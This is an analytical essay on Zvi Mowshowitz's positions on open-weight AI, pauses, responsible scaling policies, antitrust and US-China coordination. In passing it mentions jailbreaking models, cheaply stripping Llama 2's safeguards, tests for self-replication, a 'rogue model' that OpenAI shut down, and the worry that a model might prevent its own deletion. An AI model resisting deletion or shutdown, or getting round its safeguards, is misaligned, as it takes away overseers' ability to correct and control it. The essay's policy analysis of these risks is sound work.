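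In response, Mowshowitz said he would "happily" take a deal that let developers publish a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 if the whole world then enforced a ban on publishing anything stronger. He expected an open GPT-4 to help people do many kinds of everyday harm, and to show whether a model stripped of its safeguards could guide someone through making a biological weapon. But he thought it almost certainly would not end the world. He thought a GPT-5-level model probably wouldn't be powerful enough to doom humanity either, but he wasn't confident enough to be comfortable.

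The deal shows that he objected only to releasing the weights of models above a certain level of capability. But nobody could offer such a deal, and he expected an open GPT-4 to build support for opening its successor.

His tone hardened in the autumn. In September, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that open source would help America develop tools faster than its adversary. Mowshowitz replied that the adversary knew how to copy and paste. The heading "Open Source AI is Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This" seems to have first appeared in his early October roundup, after the French company Mistral released a model with almost no safety training, and it recurred in November. Mowshowitz deducted ten million points for the release but awarded "ten out of ten for style" because Mistral had not pretended that the model was safe.

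The Executive Order left open whether to restrict the release of model weights. It told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of dual-use foundation models, and to report to the president. Mowshowitz spent only a few sentences on this in *On the Executive Order*. He asked whether open-sourcing such a model was the worst thing a developer could do or a risk worth taking for faster progress, and encouraged readers to respond to the consultation, especially those with credentials that officials would recognise. In its July 2024 report, the department advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights yet.

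He went further when he answered reactions to the Order. One critic feared that open developers could not comply with the requirement to report how they protected their weights. Mowshowitz said they could send an email saying they had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. If officials found that answer unacceptable and banned such models, he would support the ban.

He also suggested that a future safety test might require the developer of an open model to show that the model stayed safe after any fine-tuning that used up to 1% of its original training compute. Websites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face, would have to keep out any that had not passed. At Clark's price for a run of 10^26 operations, 1% is about $1.2 million, roughly 1,500 times what it cost to strip Llama 2 of its safeguards. Mowshowitz accepted that perhaps no open model above a certain level could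 pass, and wrote that this was "the whole point."

### Defending the targets

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, were more hopeful about openness. They saw the Order as mildly good for it because it imposed no licences and set the reporting threshold well above any open project. They doubted that anyone could keep capable AI away from bad actors, so they wanted governments to strengthen the targets of attacks, such as computer networks and the supply of synthetic DNA. They shared part of Mowshowitz's premise. AI Snake Oil's *Sitemap* (2023), the index of their newsletter, lists a post titled "Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones".

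Their approach has a large practical advantage because a well-defended laboratory or power station is safer from attackers whether they use open models, stolen models, foreign models or no AI at all. Closed models were also less secure than the argument against open ones implied. Mowshowitz wrote in August 2023 that every major system on the market was trivial to "jailbreak", meaning that a determined user could use prompts to get around its safeguards.

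Mowshowitz supported better defences but didn't think they would be enough. If bad actors had unrestricted frontier models, he had "zero idea how that could end non-badly". He explained why in *AI #27*, in a reply to Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued that AI could defend against AI, for instance by helping to make vaccines against engineered viruses. He said that defenders have to choose their protections in advance, while attackers can study them and strike wherever they are weakest. He also argued that vaccinating a population would cost many orders of magnitude more than the cheapest attack still available. Keeping up with hostile AI, he thought, would require people to hand more and more control to the AI protecting them.

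His claim that attackers usually have the advantage was sound for biology, where a defence has to reach billions of people. In software, though, one engineer can repair a flaw and millions of machines can install the repair at almost no cost. A defender can also use the same open model to find the flaw first. The claim therefore needs separate support for each kind of attack, and he gave little for computer security.

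Open weights also help safety researchers, who need to look inside a model to learn how it works. Mowshowitz agreed that Llama 2 had sped up this research, but asked whether researchers could instead use weaker models, get a laboratory to cooperate, or run experiments on weights they could not copy. These substitutes are workable if the laboratories are willing, but his proposal would leave outsiders no other way to study the strongest models.

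### The fear of concentrated power

Some critics feared companies that would keep their weights private more than people who might misuse open ones. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that restrictions would not stop powerful groups, because they could train their own models or get existing ones through theft, bribery or blackmail. He warned that everyone else would lose access to humanity's most powerful technology, and that those groups might become stronger than any state. In *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*, an October 2023 issue of his newsletter, Andrew Ng wrote that some of the large companies lobbying for licences would prefer not to compete with open source.

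Mowshowitz argued mainly that releasing the weights would threaten liberty more than restricting them would. He predicted that once people saw what open access to very powerful AI had unleashed, governments would turn to far more authoritarian measures than limits on release. He also mocked the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who had argued that nuclear weapons became safer once many countries had them, by agreeing that releasing AI openly was about as good for safety as giving nuclear weapons to everyone who wanted them.

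These replies don't address Howard's concern. A world where many people can build weapons may well be worse than one where a few companies control AI, but those companies could still abuse their position. Mowshowitz had reason to take this seriously, since he wrote that September that even if humans still controlled enormous wealth from AI, nothing guaranteed that they would share it decently. He had also said that he could tolerate regulatory capture by the leading companies. If the public can't have the weights, it needs some other check on the people who do, and he offered little besides regulators, whom he distrusted.

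Howard's point about theft also raises a practical problem. Mowshowitz wrote in October that no important foundation model was known to have leaked, despite the lack of military-grade security, and that nobody outside Microsoft had the source code of Windows. The Windows claim was wrong, because the code for Windows XP had appeared online in 2020. Companies can keep secrets for years, but a policy that relies on keeping weights secret also needs to work if they leak.

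### Release after a delay

Several people looked for a position between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) concluded that developers should not open-source a model, "at least not initially", if its risks were extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. It also explored other ways of sharing models and recommended that governments and standards bodies help make them safe. Mowshowitz found the language too cautious and complained that the paper considered only misuse, never loss of human control, but he thought misuse alone was enough to make the case against release.

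In *Thoughts on open source AI*, AI safety researcher Sam Marks (2023) proposed a middle course, in which developers would release a model once society had prepared for it. He said he only about half endorsed the post. The idea fits well with defending the targets. If a new model can find holes in common software, its developer could let the software's owners use it first and publish the weights after they had fixed the holes.

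Delaying a release helps only if the defences prepared in the meantime keep working. Mowshowitz feared that people would keep improving an open model for years after its release, so defences that were adequate on the first day might fail later. Some threats may also have no affordable defence. His GPT-4 deal would still have allowed delayed release, since it would have let developers publish a model that was then the best in the world.

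The remaining disagreement is whether the limit should move. Belrose wanted regulators to judge a model against the best current systems, because the harm it could do depended on its relative power. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that increasingly harmful models would then become legal simply because someone had invented worse ones. His objection is decisive if an old model can still cause a catastrophe on its own. If newer AI can block the older model, Belrose's rule makes more sense than a permanent ban at GPT-4's level.

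### Open weights in 2026

Developers soon passed the limit in Mowshowitz's imagined deal. Meta published Llama 3.1, which roughly matched GPT-4, in July 2024. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. By 2026 the best open models were Chinese and trailed the best closed ones by some months. No open model had caused anything like the disaster Mowshowitz feared, which is consistent with his belief that a GPT-5-level model was probably not dangerous enough to cause one.

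In July 2026 a group of companies published a letter supporting open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it, and Microsoft backed it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed later. In *AI #179 Part 2* Mowshowitz dismissed the letter as standard platitudes. He said the signatories had again claimed that open models were safer for reasons that apply to open software but mostly not to weights. He also updated his old heading to "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Adding "Frontier" made it more accurate, since he had never thought that every open model was dangerous.

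Much of his attack was about the companies' motives. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells computing services, so both gain if the models that run on them are cheap. He quoted the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, who joked that he looked forward to Nvidia opening its driver software and Microsoft opening Windows. The companies do apply the principle of openness selectively, but the principle could still be right. When people accused Sam Altman of self-interest in 2023, Mowshowitz had agreed that ideally they would judge regulation on its merits.

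The letter bears on a disagreement from October 2023, when a LessWrong commenter urged Mowshowitz not to fight the open-source community yet. The commenter expected its members to change their minds once AI seemed more real to them and people had misused open models to cause harm. Mowshowitz predicted that they would treat every release without a catastrophe as more evidence that openness was good. Support for the letter suggests that he was right about the politics, though many signatories also had money at stake. The commenter's prediction has been tested less, because it depended on serious and visible misuse.

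Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a new bill for emergency shutdowns, assumes that a provider can switch its model off, as OpenAI did with its rogue model. Nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded, and the bill exempts open models. Mowshowitz supported the bill but noted the irony that open models were getting special treatment because they were "inherently unsafe in this way".

He made a similar complaint about the first criticism he saw of the FRONTIER Act. The critic conceded that the bill would not kill open source but called it awful because a regulator could later change the thresholds. Mowshowitz replied that no law could protect the public from catastrophe while also guaranteeing everyone an unconditional right to publish any model. His logic is sound, but a law could still allow publication by default and let officials block a particular model on evidence that it was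 dangerous.

Chinese models are the hardest for American officials to block. The Trump administration regarded the use of Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as a security risk and considered banning it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also met several laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up. Mowshowitz feared that the talks could lead to public money for companies that would make the safety problem worse. His 2023 plan to hold Hugging Face responsible would make foreign models harder to find in the United States, but Chinese companies could still publish them and people abroad could still use them.

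## Did he want a pause, and how were companies and countries to coordinate?

Mowshowitz wanted the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter, but he expected it to have almost no direct effect. By his count, at most four organisations could train a model stronger than GPT-4 in that time. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* he pointed out that they could keep collecting data, fine-tuning their models and building products during the pause. OpenAI could use its chips for GPT-4, then start GPT-5 six months late with methods almost six months more advanced. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 anyway.

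Mowshowitz valued the pause mainly as practice in coordinating. He thought people often fail to cooperate because they don't trust others to do the same, and that a small agreement would give companies some of that trust. He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that anyone who wants coordination later should start early, as biologists did in 1975 when they met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. "When it isn't too early, it is already too late," he wrote. The companies could use the six months to agree on serious safety tests, and governments could build on those. He thought the pause was unlikely to happen, and it didn't.

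But a pause that requires almost no sacrifice from companies is weak evidence that they would accept one that requires a large sacrifice. It might have got them used to talking to each other, but cooperating would have been harder when one of them had to give up a lead.

### Objections to the pause

Mowshowitz worried most that the letter's burden of proof came close to an undeclared ban, though he called a full halt reasonable to want, "if not now then reasonably soon". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked when, on the signatories' reasoning, it would ever be safe to resume. Mowshowitz answered that he would resume once existential risk was acceptably low, and that he would settle for many robust checks rather than a mathematical proof. Aaronson also asked why the pause should last six months. Mowshowitz thought that six weeks would accomplish nothing and that nobody would agree to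 six years.

Mowshowitz accepted that regulation's poor record and the burden of enforcement were arguments against a longer pause. He also took seriously the risk of an "overhang". If chips and methods keep improving while nobody trains a large model, the first developer to resume can make a sudden jump in capability, and safety tests are least reliable when a model is much stronger than its predecessors. He thought six months was too short for an overhang to matter.

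Mowshowitz thought Tyler Cowen led the opposition. By Mowshowitz's account, Cowen doubted that the American government could regulate AI well, expected a temporary measure to become permanent, and warned about losing to China. He also asked how long the whole effort would take, and why the signatories had not first assembled a broad coalition that included politicians and clergy. Someone who distrusts the institutions that would take over after the first six months could reasonably ask these questions, and would want to know who would run the next stage before supporting this one.

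Mowshowitz replied that nobody could answer all this in a two-page letter. He compared Cowen's demands to refusing a ceasefire until both sides had settled their future trade agreement. He also said that Cowen's point about temporary programmes did not apply, because the pause was not a government programme. He was mistaken, since the signatories had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly, and Cowen was entitled to object to one. Mowshowitz made the same mistake when he said that the cost of government enforcement did not count against the initial pause.

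Leopold Aschenbrenner, another critic, worried that calling for a pause in 2023 would be a false alarm that weakened later ones. This objection was awkward for Mowshowitz, who did not think the next model was likely to be dangerous either. His case for starting early depended on the public understanding that the pause was a rehearsal, but the signatories had described an emergency.

### Companies' promises to stop

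By the autumn, the debate had moved to promises that each company could make alone. METR, the testing group that had examined GPT-4 as part of ARC, gave the original definition in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In such a policy, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop releasing or training stronger models until those protections improve.

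Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used for laboratories, and put its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it became useful for catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. To check for those signs, testers would give the model ten tries at each task in a set and credit it with any task it completed at least once. Completing half the tasks would count as showing those signs. The scoring is strict, since a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten would get credit for it about 65 per cent of the time.

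Anthropic planned to repeat the tests each time a model's effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test could then reach two thirds of the dangerous level before the next. Mowshowitz objected that this margin was safe only if capabilities grew smoothly, which he was not willing to assume.

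Anthropic would stop training if the alarm went off before it had the next level's protections in place. If a model turned out to have already passed the next level, the company would lock up the weights and consider deleting them. Mowshowitz wanted deletion to be automatic at level 4 and above, because shareholders, the government or the model itself might prevent it later. He also disliked Anthropic's plan to stop adding customers and assess the risks if a model already on sale proved more capable than anyone had thought. He would have shut the model down first and discussed the risks afterwards.

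He subtitled *AI #35*, published on 26 October, "Responsible Scaling Policies". Debate over these policies (RSPs) was then at its height. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Responsible Scaling Policies*, lists "RSPs are pauses done right", from 14 October, and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong", from 25 October.

Mowshowitz gave his full verdict that December in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. He thought no company had come close to a responsible policy on which models to train, though Anthropic had something approaching one on which models to release. He also credited Anthropic with arranging its finances so that it could afford to stop. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, but its new document contained no numbers or commitments. Meta would not even promise to withhold the weights of a sufficiently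 capable model.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, identified the main gap in Anthropic's policy. The company would stop training only if it lacked certain security measures, which it could put in place whenever it liked. No discovery about the model itself would necessarily stop the next training run. Mowshowitz agreed. The criticism is serious because it means the policy restricted releases much more than training. Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before training beyond level 3, but it would write that definition itself.

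Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and advised Anthropic on its tests, was more favourable. He put the chance that the level 3 alarm would come before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". Mowshowitz wanted companies to write such numbers into their policies. Where Anthropic had called a failure "unlikely", he hoped it meant at least 99 per cent safety, and preferably 99.9. Christiano agreed that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, but he thought it would be costly and politically difficult, and did not want it to be the only option. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for law.

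Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, rejected the whole approach. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he judged that none of the companies' policies was close to adequate and that nobody could scale frontier AI responsibly. He wanted developers to scale no further unless they stated a reason for doing so. Mowshowitz called Soares "the world's toughest crowd" but adopted part of this idea. He wanted companies at level 4 and above to show why they needed to take the risk, as well as what precautions they had taken.

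Siméon Campos, who wrote the "Done Wrong" post, objected to clauses that let a company relax its rules if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. Every developer can point to somebody worse. Mowshowitz thought a company that decided to race should have to break its own policy publicly and accept the consequences. This seems right to me as a matter of incentives, but only an agreement or a law can help a careful company that is losing to a reckless one.

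Mowshowitz, like Christiano, cared most about whether these policies would make good regulation easier or replace it. He complained that Anthropic had portrayed people who wanted stronger action as extreme. He was therefore pleased when its chief executive, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, called the policies a prototype for regulation and not a substitute. His complaint that ARC had also been unclear was less fair, since METR had written on its original page that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

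California and New York have since required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which supports Christiano's prediction. But the companies still write the frameworks, and critics feared in 2023 that governments would turn existing policies into law and go no further. Companies can also revise them. Mowshowitz did not object to a company strengthening its policy alone, but he wanted outside oversight of any attempt to weaken one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends Anthropic's 2026 revision, one of the people who developed the idea with METR asked readers to treat the policies as "works in progress rather than sacred cows". That is sensible for tests that turn out to be badly designed, but a promise to stop does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it when it would have to stop.

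### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

In March 2023 Mowshowitz rejected as "simply false" a claim he had heard at a gathering, that companies could not legally agree to a pause or put anything ahead of their core business, whatever the risks. In November, while answering reactions to the Executive Order, he wrote that antitrust rules "explicitly prohibit" agreements to proceed safely instead of racing, and that almost nobody had confronted this.

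Mowshowitz's reply fits only one of the two claims made by the person at the gathering. American directors have wide discretion to give up profit to avoid a disaster, so a company may choose to stop training on its own. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision by competitors to hold back a product is the kind of thing it targets. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding because competition would make buildings unsafe.

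In March he was probably thinking mainly about the duty to pursue profit, and by November he had probably learned or remembered more about antitrust. But the two statements conflict on agreements, and he did not acknowledge this. The later one is closer to the law, although "explicitly" is too strong because the Act does not mention safety and courts weigh many agreements case by case. He had qualified the March statement by adding that, if the law really did forbid a pause, this would be a strong argument for regulation. A government can order every company to stop without any agreement among them.

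In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower development ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown"). Under American law, similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The risk of such a suit might lead a cautious company lawyer to advise against discussing a pause with a competitor, even though the suit does not show that a pause is illegal.

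### China

Critics of a pause often said that China would carry on regardless. Mowshowitz first suggested a way to deal with this in *AI #12*, in May 2023, when he asked whether China would agree if the United States made access to A100s and other top chips conditional on audits or on physically tracking how China used them. He did not develop the idea. The United States would have something to offer and could stop deliveries if inspectors found cheating. But it could not take back the chips it had already delivered, and inspectors would never see the ones that China had obtained in other ways.

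In October 2022 the American government barred sales of the most powerful chips to China, but Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials concluded that the chips still on sale allowed training close to the cutting edge, and they tightened the rules on 17 October 2023. CSIS also reported that Chinese buyers were smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services, and that about 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. Heim thought a cluster at the Executive Order's reporting threshold would need close to that many H100s, though the chips in China were not all H100s or all in one place. The Order dealt with part of the cloud problem by requiring American providers to report foreign customers.

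Stricter controls could have given China more to gain from Mowshowitz's bargain. But they also gave China a stronger reason to smuggle chips and make its own, and each chip it got that way would have weakened America's position in any later negotiation.

In *On the Executive Order*, he complained that China was missing from the list of countries the White House had worked with. As far as he could tell, this was because the Americans had never asked it. China might refuse, he wrote, "but there is only one way to find out." He thought officials greatly exaggerated the danger of losing a race to China, and compared their fears to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

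Two days after Biden signed the Order, a Chinese vice minister spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz called the meeting a success, mainly because South Korea and France had agreed to hold further ones. He was disappointed that the declaration did not mention extinction, and that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who had spoken plainly about it before, avoided it in his closing speech. He liked the plan to let countries make their own rules for ordinary AI while cooperating on frontier models, much the same division he wanted at home.

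Mowshowitz was more excited by a statement from a group of Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yoshua Bengio. They called for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Mowshowitz called the statement "the real thing", but said he did not know how much influence the Chinese signatories had on their government.

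Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and attended the summit, reported that some participants had argued for building ever larger models because their opponents would not stop. Mowshowitz replied that people who make this argument are themselves the opponents who will not stop, and asked, "Have you tried being willing to stop if others also stop?"

Whether that is a good answer depends on what each side wants. Suppose a country values both sides stopping at 3, both racing at 1, stopping alone at 0 and racing alone at 2. It does better by stopping if it thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to stop too, so talks that build confidence can end the race. If it values racing alone at more than 3, it will race whatever it expects the other side to do, and only inspections and penalties will change that. People who think the winner of the race would lose control of its own AI will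 put a low value on racing alone. Mowshowitz thought so, but he had little evidence that the leaders of either country shared this view. He noted that the American national security establishment worried only about foreign adversaries misusing AI.

He also argued that China was far behind in capability but ahead of the West in safety rules. The capability gap has since shrunk to some months, so a six-month pause by American companies alone would now erase much of their lead. China has been willing to talk, however. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and in 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. None of this limited how either country trained its models, so it is not evidence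 that China would accept inspectors.

### What he kept in 2026

Mowshowitz judged the American bills of 2026 by standards he had applied to company promises in 2023. His support for Lieu's shutdown bill fits his view that a company should switch off an unexpectedly capable model first and discuss it later. His complaint that the FRONTIER Act sets no limit on catastrophic risk matches his criticism of Anthropic for writing "unlikely" without giving a number. In March 2023 he had hoped a handful of companies would begin by agreeing among themselves, but by 2026 he was asking Congress to set the limit.
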